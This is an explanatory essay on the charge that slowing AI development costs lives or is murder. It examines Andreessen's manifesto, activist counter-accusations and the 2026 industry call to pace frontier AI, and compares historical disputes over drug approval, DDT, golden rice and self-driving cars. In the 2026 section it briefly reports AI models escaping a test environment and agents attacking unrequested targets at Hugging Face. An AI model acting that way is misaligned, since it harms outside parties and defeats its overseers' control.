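# The charge that slowing AI development costs lives and amounts to murder

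## What does the charge that slowing AI is murder say, and who makes it?

Artificial intelligence may save many lives, for example by speeding up the search for cures or making roads safer. Some people who expect this argue that whoever slows AI down is responsible for the people who die before the help arrives. This accusation, here called the lethal-delay charge, is in its strongest form an accusation of murder. Its best-known proponent is Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder".

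People who use doom rhetoric, publicly warning that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, sometimes make the opposite accusation, that AI developers are committing or attempting murder by building it.

Safety advocates and accelerationists disagree about a slowdown, which here means any deliberate delay to AI, whether by regulation, a voluntary pause at the companies, a moratorium or a treaty. An objection to one of these measures can fail to apply to another. Most proposals aim at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and the usual fear behind them is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Safety advocates campaign for limits on AI because of its dangers. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, introduced business readers to two of their groups: PauseAI, whose American branch had recently demonstrated on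 Capitol Hill, and Stop AI. Accelerationists hold that people should develop AI as fast as possible. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is their online movement, and its members often call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

The Axios article *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* describes critics in neither camp, many of them academics, who think both sides are peddling hype and would rather talk about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

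### Andreessen's two sentences

The manifesto is about 5,200 words long, most of it short declarations that begin "We believe". Andreessen posted it on 16 October 2023, on his own Substack and on his firm's site. He argues that everything good comes from economic growth, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that free markets are the best way to organise it. In a section on intelligence, he calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says it can save lives if people let it. He says medicine is in the stone age compared with what human and machine intelligence could achieve together, and that AI could fix scores of common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

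Andreessen made the charge in two consecutive sentences. He wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and then called deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" a form of murder. He did not estimate how many people would die, explain which AI would have saved them, or cite a source before moving on to how machines can augment human intelligence. At the end of the manifesto, he listed some fifty "patron saints", including two pseudonymous e/acc accounts, and recommended reading them in lieu of endnotes and citations.

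The word "any" makes no exception for a delay that is short, well spent, or confined to one dangerous kind of system. He also called the deaths themselves murder, without saying who commits it.

The lack of a culprit is more noticeable later in the manifesto. Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen wrote that "we have enemies", but that these are bad ideas, not bad people. He said society has suffered a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and against life, under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "Precautionary Principle". The last is roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until somebody has shown it to be safe. He called it deeply immoral and blamed it for holding back nuclear power. His list of enemies also includes stagnation, bureaucracy, central planning, regulatory capture,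 cartels, experts who play God with other people's lives, and "deceleration", which he grouped with degrowth and depopulation as a nihilistic wish for more suffering and death.

Andreessen described the people who hold these ideas as "captured" and suffering from resentment. He proposed to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted and invited them to become allies, which is an unusual way to treat people accused of murder. One can read the enemies section as a sincere limit on the earlier accusation. One can also argue that only people can commit murder, so a reader who takes the word seriously will look for the people responsible. The text supports both readings, and Andreessen didn't choose between them in it.

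### Cost, wrong and murder

Those two sentences contain three claims that can stand or fall separately:

- Slowing AI costs lives. This is a claim of fact.
- Someone who slows AI thereby wrongs the people who die. This is a moral claim.
- The wrong is murder. This is a label for the wrong, and a very strong one.

A decision can lead to a death without being murder, as an example from outside AI shows. Suppose a city closes a cracked bridge for repairs, an ambulance has to take a longer route, and the patient dies on the way. This may well be a counterfactual death, meaning one that would not have occurred if the city had acted differently. Whether the city wronged the patient is a separate question that depends on how bad the cracks were and whether the engineers could have worked faster. Even if the closure was a bad mistake, hardly anyone would call the engineers murderers.

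With AI, the factual claim is already difficult to establish. Counting the deaths requires knowing what faster AI development would have achieved, how much sooner, and whether hospitals and carmakers would have used the results. Andreessen's own examples differ in how much they depend on frontier models. A pause confined to those models might hardly affect software that prevents car crashes, which need not be frontier AI, but a general speed-up of medical research might depend on them heavily.

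A slowdown that makes a global catastrophe less likely could save more lives than are lost to the delay. Whether it would depends on the catastrophe probability, the estimated chance that advanced AI kills everyone, which people in the field often call p(doom). Andreessen did not weigh this risk, since he had listed "existential risk" as one of the names of the demoralization campaign. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the trade-off in a 2026 paper. Whether it favors a slowdown also depends on whose lives are counted. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. It gives great weight to people who are sick today and none to the later generations that extinction would prevent from being born. Andreessen himself wanted those generations to exist, and hoped for a population of 50 billion or more.

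The important word for Andreessen's moral claim is "prevented". A legislature that forbids a company to build a medical AI does what philosophers call preventing aid, which means stopping a rescuer from saving someone. They distinguish this from killing the victim and from merely failing to help, as a company does if it never gets round to building the AI. The lethal-delay charge looks most plausible against people who prevent aid and weaker against a company that slows its own work, unless that company somehow owed the world its product by a certain date. Andreessen does not distinguish between these cases when he writes of "any deceleration".

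The word "murder" is the weakest part of the charge. Murder ordinarily means killing someone unlawfully and on purpose, and a regulator who delays an AI model doesn't want anybody to die and usually doesn't break a law. Andreessen's phrase "a form of murder" softens the accusation a little. The label still matters, because most people think it is sometimes acceptable to harm someone to stop a threat to themselves or others, and an ongoing mass murder is about the clearest threat there could be. Andreessen himself called for argument and for building things, not for force.

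### "Attempted murder of everyone"

Stop AI, a small activist group, reverses Andreessen's charge. According to Tan's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the group said its protests were meant to hinder OpenAI in its "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing". Stop AI wants to end the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. It describes itself as non-violent, and its members planned a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's offices in October 2024.

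That wording is second-hand and needs some caution. Garry Tan, an investor, quoted it in a polemic against the whole safety movement after an attack in April 2026 on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disputes part of what Tan and other commentators said about the suspect. Stop AI used more restrained language in a document it wrote after OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December 2024. There it demanded a permanent ban on AGI and the closure of OpenAI, on the ground that the company is "knowingly risking everyone's lives".

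Knowingly risking lives is usually called recklessness. It differs from attempted murder, which requires an intent to kill, because the person taking the risk may hope that nobody dies. If Tan quoted the group correctly, Stop AI made the same leap as Andreessen, from deaths that a course of action might cause to an intent to cause them.

Most doom rhetoric doesn't use the word "murder". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill all of humanity by 2030. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", a charge of recklessness, in a post that drew more than 70 million views, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, made a similar charge when he told The Indian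 Express, for *The AI safety debate*, that what AI companies are doing "could kill us all". He called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium.

Tan argued that language of this kind had led a 20-year-old to think that firebombing a house was self-defence. His argument is close to what others call stochastic terrorism, though he didn't use the term, which is a disputed label for public rhetoric said to make violence by some unknown listener more likely without calling for it. He also rejected the accusation itself, writing that AI developers are not committing mass murder but building tools that are transforming medicine. He did not turn the charge round and say that the other side was causing deaths.

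### How people took it in October 2023

Andreessen published the manifesto while Washington was considering rules for AI. Axios noted in its news report that he was due on 24 October at a forum on AI held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The same report paraphrased the murder sentence as a remark about "any pause on AI development", and 404 Media headlined its article *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*. The sentence contains neither "pause" nor "regulation". Regulation is a fair guess at what he had in mind, given the timing and how much of the manifesto defends markets against planners. But both paraphrases narrowed the claim, which, taken literally, also covers a company that voluntarily holds back a model for safety testing.

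404 Media also complained that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, because hardly anybody opposes technology as such; people disagree about which uses of it to allow and who gets a say. It added that venture capitalists like him stand to gain the most if that debate takes place only in markets. This is probably true, and it's a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't show that nobody would die because of a slowdown.

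*Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, a column in Axios, was fairly sympathetic to the idea that AI saves lives. It quoted in full the passage about car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and said Andreessen would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than the innovation itself if he had stopped there. It objected to his list of enemies, which it also found inconsistent with his own affairs, since his firm has a written code of ethics and he sat on the board of Meta, which employs a large trust and safety workforce. The column did not mention the murder sentence, which comes directly after the passage it praised.

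Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur who often criticises the AI industry, objected to the manifesto's moral tone. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he complained that Andreessen had declared everybody who disagrees with him "both immoral and an Enemy". Taken literally, that's a little unfair, because the manifesto exempts people from its list of enemies, but the exemption didn't stop Marcus from reading it as an attack on people who disagree. Marcus also called himself a techno-optimist, and said that optimism about the long run means working on the risks, not treating people who see them as the enemy.

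Others defended much the same position that week and caused far less of a stir. Jones (2023), in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, compared the manifesto with a talk that Altman gave a day later. Altman said that AGI would help humanity solve all sorts of problems, and predicted that in ten years people would wonder how anyone could have said they didn't want it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told critics at another conference that AI was "not the problem but the solution". Jones thought that Altman often differed little from Andreessen in substance. Both held that safety concerns shouldn't stand in the way of releasing new technology.

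On the murder line, the difference is one of substance as well as tone. Altman and Ng both claimed that AI will do a great deal of good, which implies that people would lose something by going without it. Neither said that those who want to go slower are wronging anybody. They made something like the factual claim but not the other two, which made their case less forceful, but people seem to have been more willing to listen to it.

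### The charge in 2025 and 2026

Andreessen has not retracted the sentence. On 1 January 2026 his firm reposted the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto, with a link to the full text, and the original manifesto is still on his Substack. But no prominent person seems to have explicitly repeated the murder accusation in 2025 or 2026.

The version of the charge that circulates is softer. One defender of Bostrom's paper argued online that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people, including the readers and their parents, by delaying medical progress, and that safety advocates treat this harm as a taboo subject. This argument includes the factual claim and much of the moral one, but doesn't use the word "murder". It is better than the original charge because the defender asks for an honest count of the harm and accuses no one of a crime.

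In the summer of 2026 the charge gained new targets, because some of the people building AI were now asking for a slower pace. In July, AI models being tested at OpenAI escaped their closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code and models. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They said they were worried that the companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

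They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* quotes the request. Altman didn't sign, but said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down voluntarily.

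Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting, but his proposal would still deliberately delay AI, which by the manifesto's wording will cost lives.

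The Indian Express gathered replies to Amodei from the industry's best-known figures in *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman, Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed with him. David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, was critical and told the companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel by another name. The article does not quote Andreessen, and nobody it does quote said that a slower pace would kill patients or amount to murder.

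Other critics raised similar objections. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, the investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving because slowing down suits companies that are already ahead. The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* quotes President Trump on a "SICK conspiracy" that would only benefit China, and a Chinese state newspaper on a "Cold War playbook" aimed at Beijing. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) is a hostile opinion piece that argues from the freedom to build and from earlier warnings that came to nothing. It mentions medicine only in passing, as one of the fields in which AI improved after those warnings.

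The well-known opponents of a slowdown had every reason to use their strongest argument, and they didn't make the murder charge. Press round-ups are a small sample, though, and someone on social media may well have called Amodei a murderer. The opponents did use other parts of Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, which listed cartels, regulatory capture and experts who decide for everyone else as enemies.

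Some of the critics took positions that the charge would condemn. Sacks said in The Indian Express that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the companies to agree not to build it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against an industry-wide slowdown but, according to The Indian Express, pointed with some pride to his own company's decision to delay an AI agent over safety concerns. Neither man can think that any deceleration of AI is a form of murder. They object to coordinated or compulsory delay, but seem to accept a voluntary pause at a single company.

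Amodei, who was asking for a delay, came closest to stating the harm it would do. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that medicine could not have treated fifty years ago. He wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits. He therefore grants much of the factual claim, but he still favors slowing down because he thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He dismissed the pause that others had called for in 2023, the year of the manifesto, reasoning that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By that reasoning, the same delay could be well worth it three years later.

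## Where has the same charge been made before?

Critics of American drug regulation were adding up the sickness and death they blamed on slow approvals fifty years before Andreessen's manifesto. Later disputes over a pesticide, a genetically modified rice and driverless cars led to blunter accusations of killing. All four disputes are old enough to check how accurate the figures were.

### Drug approval and the invisible graveyard

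The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a European remedy for morning sickness that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Pandolfi, whose newsletter essay *The Invisible Graveyard* is otherwise hostile to the FDA, grants that Kelsey may have saved thousands of American lives. President Kennedy gave her a medal, and Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe.

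The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the money the new requirement kept patients from wasting on useless drugs with the benefits they lost because higher costs led companies to bring out fewer good ones. He used expert evaluations of drugs to help estimate both. He estimated that the lost benefits were far larger, and that the net harm was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. This figure expresses lost welfare in money and is not an estimate of deaths.

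Popular accounts made the findings sound deadlier. Milton Friedman presented them in a Newsweek column in 1973, and Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) told its libertarian readers that the amendments had halved the number of new drugs introduced each year without making useless drugs any rarer. It put the net cost at $300 to $400 million a year "in terms of sickness and death". According to another article in Reason, Peltzman also took disasters like thalidomide into account, considering how much good two extra years of testing would do by preventing a typical one.

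By the mid-1970s critics were calling the slowdown in new drug approvals the "drug lag". They pointed out that the FDA had approved about 50 innovative drugs a year in the late 1950s and only about 17 a year in the late 1960s. A before-and-after comparison can't separate a law's effect from other changes in those years, so economists also compared the United States with other countries, particularly Britain. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) adds a comparison with "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA never assessed. It concludes that the FDA "kills and harms, on net". In *Responsibility and Regulation*, Flanigan (2018) argues that when patients die because the law kept a drug from them, those who blocked their access are morally responsible for the deaths. Whether she is right depends on the ethics of preventing aid.

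The best-known image of the victims of delay comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) that the people whom an earlier approval would have saved "are buried in an invisible graveyard". He argued that officials undercount these people because nobody sees them, and so lean towards delay. He also cited the economist Casey Mulligan's point that people who can't get a vaccine turn to substitutes, such as closing schools or cancelling medical appointments, which no regulator tests for safety or effectiveness.

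*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* uses an imaginary boy called Tommy to explain why the FDA tends to delay drugs. If a newly approved drug makes Tommy gravely ill, television reporters film him in hospital, and if he dies they interview his parents. People blame the company, the officials who approved the drug and maybe his doctor. If Tommy instead dies of a disease while the drug that would have cured him is waiting for approval, his parents will probably blame the disease. They may never have heard of the drug, and even the company that makes it couldn't say which of the patients who died would have responded to it. Nobody can sue FDA reviewers over either death, but Congress can humiliate them at a hearing over the bad approval, so a reviewer who wants to avoid that has good reason to ask for another trial. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral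 Codex Ten, blames the job rather than the people doing it. Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA* quotes him as saying that the public will "demand your head" over an unsafe drug but won't react to the lifesaving treatments an official delays.

This account of the incentives is convincing, but the people whom caution saves are mostly invisible too. Americans know what harm Kelsey spared them only because Europeans took thalidomide. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten quoted the medical researcher Thomas Chalmers on "the graveyard of discarded therapies", treatments that did so badly in trials that the patients who didn't get them were better off.

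The thalidomide case disproves any claim that delay always causes deaths. It is much weaker evidence against Peltzman's argument, because he was objecting to the proof of efficacy that Congress required in the amendments, two years after Kelsey held up the drug. When she acted, the FDA could already keep unsafe drugs off the market.

The critics' best evidence comes from AIDS drugs. In *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated that these drugs save tens of thousands of lives a year. He reasoned that if the FDA's expedited review made them available even a few years earlier, it probably averted a hundred thousand deaths. The estimate is rough, but the drugs existed and worked, and doctors knew how many people the disease was killing. Alexander agreed with an opponent of fast approvals that AIDS drugs were unusually successful, and claimed only that some other accelerated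 drugs do as well.

The FDA still requires proof that drugs work. Expedited review gave the agency's critics some of what they wanted, and even some of them still consider Kelsey a hero.

### DDT and Rachel Carson

In 1962, the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a book about the damage that careless use of pesticides was doing to wildlife and people. One of her main subjects was DDT, which also kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned DDT in 1972, eight years after Carson's death.

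Decades later, critics accused Rachel Carson of mass killing over the ban on DDT. Hudson Institute's *The Cost of Banning DDT* calls Carson and William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA when it banned DDT, the indirect cause of "more deaths than Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Genghis Khan combined". The Christian Science Monitor's *Smearing Rachel Carson* quotes a 2003 magazine article titled "Rachel Carson's Ecological Genocide". *How to Make a Villain* (Hecht, 2012) cites a page on US Senator Tom Coburn's official website about Carson "and the Death of Millions".

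The estimate behind this charge is much cruder than Peltzman's. Accusers have often combined an old claim that DDT had prevented 500 million malaria deaths in little more than two decades with a toll of 1 to 2.5 million malaria deaths a year after the ban. These figures are hard to reconcile. If DDT had been saving more than 20 million people a year, the toll without it should have been far above 2.5 million, unless other measures had replaced nearly all of its effect. Blaming Carson for the whole annual toll also assumes that DDT would have prevented every one of those deaths.

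Her defenders also dispute that malaria programmes ever lost DDT. A reply in Prospect, a British magazine, points out that the 2001 Stockholm convention, the treaty loosely described as a worldwide ban, exempts disease control, though it calls for countries to phase DDT out eventually. The reply also says the postwar campaign to eradicate malaria by spraying had failed because mosquitoes became resistant after people overused insecticides, as Carson had warned. If so, restricting DDT on farms may have saved lives by keeping it effective against malaria. Salon (2007) concedes that Carson was wrong about some of the dangers of DDT and that it can be a valuable tool against malaria, but says the evidence doesn't support blaming her for the death toll.

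Paul Offit, a professor of pediatrics and vaccine specialist, doesn't accept this defence. Carson wrote that she did not want to rule out all chemical pesticides, but Offit replies in *How Rachel Carson Cost Millions of People Their Lives* that an influential author can't tell the public that DDT causes leukemia and then expect anything less than a total ban. He adds that the World Health Organization went back to DDT in 2006, after millions had died needlessly. The Hudson Institute article explains that a ban in rich countries could have killed people in poor ones because governments that had banned DDT at home refused to pay for it abroad. A treaty exemption doesn't solve that problem, since a poor country may be free to use DDT and still unable to afford it. Defenders of the charge can also point to South America, where malaria rose steeply in many countries that stopped spraying and fell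 in Ecuador after it resumed. So the withdrawal of DDT may well have led to deaths in some places. The accusation against Carson goes much further, and holds her responsible for the later decisions of dozens of governments and donors.

LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt* summarises a book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on industry-funded doubt about science. They say that conservatives on the internet began calling Carson a mass murderer some thirty years after the DDT ban, as part of a campaign "against regulation in general". A passage quoted in LitCharts' *DDT Quotes in Merchants of Doubt* explains that DDT was a famous example of successful regulation, so persuading people that it had been a mistake would strengthen the case against other rules. An article reposted in *Articles repérés par Hervé Le Crosnier* attributes part of the campaign to the tobacco industry and says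 its aim was never to bring DDT back.

This explains why the story spread so widely long after the events, but people can repeat a true claim for bad reasons. Offit's argument is about what Carson wrote and what followed, so a reply has to address those points, regardless of who else finds the argument useful.

Carson never had to face the charge. She received the Presidential Medal of Freedom posthumously, and the EPA describes itself as her "extended shadow". As late as 2017, a Los Angeles Times column called the malaria story a myth and warned that the myth might soon return.

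### Golden rice and the "crime against humanity"

Golden rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. According to the French publication Inf'OGM, Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, told people planning to destroy field trials in 2001 that they would be accused of contributing to a crime against humanity and could defend themselves before an international court.

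In June 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates, about a third of those living, took up the phrase in an open letter, as *Nobel winners slam Greenpeace on GMO crops* (2016) reported. They called on governments to reject Greenpeace's campaign against golden rice, and ended by asking how many poor people must die "before we consider this a 'crime against humanity'" (Support Precision Agriculture, *Laureates Letter Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)*). Putting it as a question let them use the phrase without quite making the accusation. Reason made the accusation directly in its headline, *100 Nobel Laureates Demand that Greenpeace Stops Killing Poor Children*. Times Higher Education's *Nobelist* (2023) quotes one of the laureates, Sir Richard Roberts, saying that Greenpeace was "literally killing people" and that the rice could prevent two million child deaths a year.

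Golden rice has the most careful estimate of the four disputes. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, calculated what India lost because it did not introduce the rice in 2002. Their unit was the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. They took a pessimistic scenario from earlier research, in which the rice saves about 204,000 DALYs a year, roughly 9 percent of what vitamin A deficiency costs India. Then they added up the savings over time, discounting future years at 3 percent, for two starting dates:

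- A start in 2002 saves 5.567 million DALYs.
- A start in 2012 saves 4.142 million.
- The difference, about 1.425 million DALYs, is the cost of the ten-year delay.

The two economists also asked why a government would turn down such a cheap remedy. They reasoned that it must see some further cost in approving the rice, and calculated that this perceived cost was at least $1.7 billion, or 85 times the cost of introducing it. They called that sum the economic power of the opposition. The name implies that India hesitated because of campaigners, but a government might also have its own doubts about a new crop.

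People who repeated the figure often got the unit wrong. The headline of Genetic Literacy Project (2014) gave 1.4 million lives instead of 1.4 million life years, although the text quoted the study correctly. A small child who dies loses decades of healthy life, so even if every lost DALY came from a child's death, the estimate would amount to some tens of thousands of deaths over the decade. Roberts's figure of two million a year is far larger, and would require the rice to prevent nearly every death from the deficiency.

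The more serious objection concerns the starting date. Greenpeace replied to the laureates that golden rice was not yet a viable product, Sustainable Brands reported, and EcoWatch's *Greenpeace to Nobel Laureates* reports its position that the rice had "failed as a solution". The Ecologist's *Pro-GMO campaign exploits Nobel laureates in 'Golden Rice' Greenpeace attack* likewise objected to anyone implying that the crop was ready. A guest post in Scientific American, *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, argued instead that only the approval process stood in the way.

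Wesseler and Zilberman's paper contains evidence for the sceptics. They chose 2002 because developers had expected to have commercial varieties by then, which doesn't show that the varieties were ready. They also report that forms of the rice vary from 1.6 to 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and that developers bred the richer lines after the 1999 prototype. A farmer planting golden rice in 2002 might therefore have grown something far weaker than the later crop. Wesseler and Zilberman would reply that regulation itself delayed the breeders, for instance by making them remove harmless marker genes. Their later note, *Golden Rice* (2016), answered their critics and kept the main conclusion, that misguided regulations had led to the loss of millions of healthy life years. Both sides are probably partly right, which would make 1.4 million too high for the opponents' share of the blame,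 at least in the pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic scenario, the perceived cost is nearly seven times as large.

The question of whether golden rice was ready changed in 2021, when the Philippines became the first country to approve it for planting. Genetic Literacy Project's *From potential to progress* (2023) reports a first harvest of more than 100 tons in late 2022, much of it for households with undernourished children or pregnant women. By then the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace Southeast Asia and others had gone to court. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit. According to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, the judges reasoned that conflicting scientific views meant there could be grave threats to people and the environment. They cited a lack of "full scientific certainty", reasoning close to the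 precautionary principle, which Andreessen put on his list of enemies. Greenpeace called the ruling "a monumental win", while the agricultural scientists of the national science academy, NAST PHL, objected that it "unnecessarily delays" overdue innovations.

The Philippine Daily Inquirer reported that the court modified its ruling that August but kept the ban on commercial planting. PhilRice, the state institute that developed the variety, appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the ruling was still in force and the appeal undecided, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Regulators were still open to other GM rice in April 2026, when they approved a variety rich in iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

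Greenpeace faced talk of crimes against humanity and later won in court. The charge has become stronger since the laureates made it. In 2016 it was fair to say that Greenpeace was opposing a crop that breeders hadn't finished. Since 2024 its lawsuit has kept an approved and harvested food from children who lack vitamin A. The number harmed depends on how many families would have eaten the rice and how many children get the vitamin from supplements or other food.

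### Musk and the journalists

On a conference call in October 2016, Elon Musk announced that all new Tesla cars would carry the hardware for self-driving. A reporter asked how far Tesla would be responsible for a crash. In the answer printed by Inverse, Musk accepted responsibility for anything wrong with the design, then complained that the press covered the few crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and ignored the 1.2 million people who die every year in ordinary crashes. He told journalists that if a negative article dissuades people from using an autonomous vehicle, "you're killing people".

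Musk was accusing journalists, who had no power to delay anything. Unlike a regulator, who can forbid a drug, a journalist can only influence readers, who make up their own minds. His accusation also holds only if an article puts a reader off self-driving cars, the reader drives instead, and the reader has a crash that the car would have avoided. He gave no estimate of how often that happens. His figure of 1.2 million covers all deaths from human driving, much as Carson's accusers cited all deaths from malaria.

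Gizmodo quickly spotted the main gap in Musk's argument, which presumed that autonomous cars were already safer than ordinary ones. The Jakarta Post's *Tesla CEO criticism of self-driving cars can kill people* (2016) reports that he expected his technology to be at least twice as safe as a human driver, but that was a forecast, and the crashes in the news involved a system already on the road. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog replied that Autopilot itself had killed people. If a product is still dangerous, a critical article may save lives by making drivers more careful with it. Jalopnik's *It's Not Vehicular Manslaughter If You Criticize Elon Musk's Self-Driving Cars* attributed the outburst to self-interest, since it followed a question about Tesla's liability.

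Driverless cars may since have become safe enough to strengthen Musk's point, but it will take crash data to settle that. Even if they have, that wouldn't show he was right about the 2016 articles.

### When the count holds up

The believable death counts concern things that already existed and worked. Doctors had AIDS drugs and could see patients recover on them, so the remaining uncertainty was how many years the FDA had saved. The Philippines had already harvested golden rice when the court stopped it. The counts went wrong when people counted deaths from the day they hoped a product would be ready, as with golden rice in 2002, or blamed one opponent for everyone who died of the problem. Among Andreessen's examples, software that prevents car crashes is at least partly a real product, but most of the cures he hopes for are as hypothetical as golden rice was in 1999.

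It also helps to have another country to compare with. Americans could see from Europe what thalidomide would have done to them, and the drug-lag economists could use Europe to measure what American patients were missing. If one country slowed AI down alone, its citizens could eventually make the same kind of comparison. Under a worldwide moratorium, there would be no country to compare with, and both camps could go on claiming the invisible victims for decades.

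None of the accusers called for violence. Potrykus threatened to bring opponents before a court, and the Scientific American post called for them to be held accountable. At least one physical attack came from the other side, when activists opposed to golden rice attacked a test field in the Philippines. Someone may still have threatened an FDA official, a Greenpeace campaigner or a car journalist because of such rhetoric. The four cases are also a weak guide to what might happen to AI safety advocates, because the most extreme language was aimed at Rachel Carson, who had been dead for decades, and most of the anger over drugs and rice was aimed at large organisations.

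## How many lives could a slowdown in AI cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. Opponents of a slowdown often cite the daily figure, which is a useful upper limit because AI can't save more people than die. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* gives a slightly lower total of 60.0 million for 2023, or about 164,000 a day. The toll of a slowdown includes only the deaths that AI would have prevented without the delay. For simplicity, the calculation at first leaves out the risk that AI itself causes a catastrophe, though that risk could change the result completely.

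Better AI would do little about some of those 60 million deaths. Five million of the dead are children under five, and millions of these children die from causes that doctors already know how to prevent. Their families mostly lack clean water, vaccines and clinics. New discoveries would matter more for heart disease, which accounts for 32 percent of all deaths, and for cancer, which accounts for 18 percent. Many of these patients are old, so a cure might give them five more years rather than fifty. A count of lives ignores that difference, and people easily confuse lives with life years, as in the headline that turned golden rice's lost life years into lost lives.

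### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a technology will eventually prevent D deaths a year. It won't do so at once, because people need time to build, approve and buy it, so the number of deaths it prevents climbs from zero and levels off at D. If a slowdown moves this whole curve back by T years, then

lives lost = D × T

On a chart, the delayed curve has the same shape as the original but runs T years behind it at every height from zero to D. The gap between them is T years wide and D deaths a year high, so its area, T × D, is the number of people who die because of the delay. This total doesn't depend on how quickly the technology spreads. If the technology eventually prevents 10,000 deaths a year, a two-year delay results in 20,000 more deaths whether adoption takes five years or thirty.

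For example, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. If driverless cars one day replaced every human driver and prevented 80 percent of these deaths, D would be about 29,300, and moving the whole curve back by one year would lead to about 29,300 more deaths.

If Americans replaced one car in twenty each year, those deaths would be spread over twenty years, at about 1,470 a year, because the delayed country would always be a twentieth of its cars behind. If carmakers caught up after five years, about 7,300 people would die because of the delay, a quarter of the full number.

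D can also shrink in the meantime. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*, American road deaths fell from 41,025 in 2023 to 36,640 in 2025, though hardly anybody travelled in a driverless car. They fell by another 4.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026. If human drivers keep getting safer, driverless cars will have fewer deaths to prevent.

The easiest mistake is to set T to the delay in the AI rather than the delay in the benefit. Suppose a company would finish its driverless software in January 2030, but officials need until September 2030 to write the licensing rules, whatever the company does. If a slowdown delays the software by a year, the cars reach the road in January 2031, four months late, which means about 9,800 more deaths rather than the 29,300 from a full year's delay. A six-month slowdown causes no extra deaths, because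 the software would still be ready before the rules.

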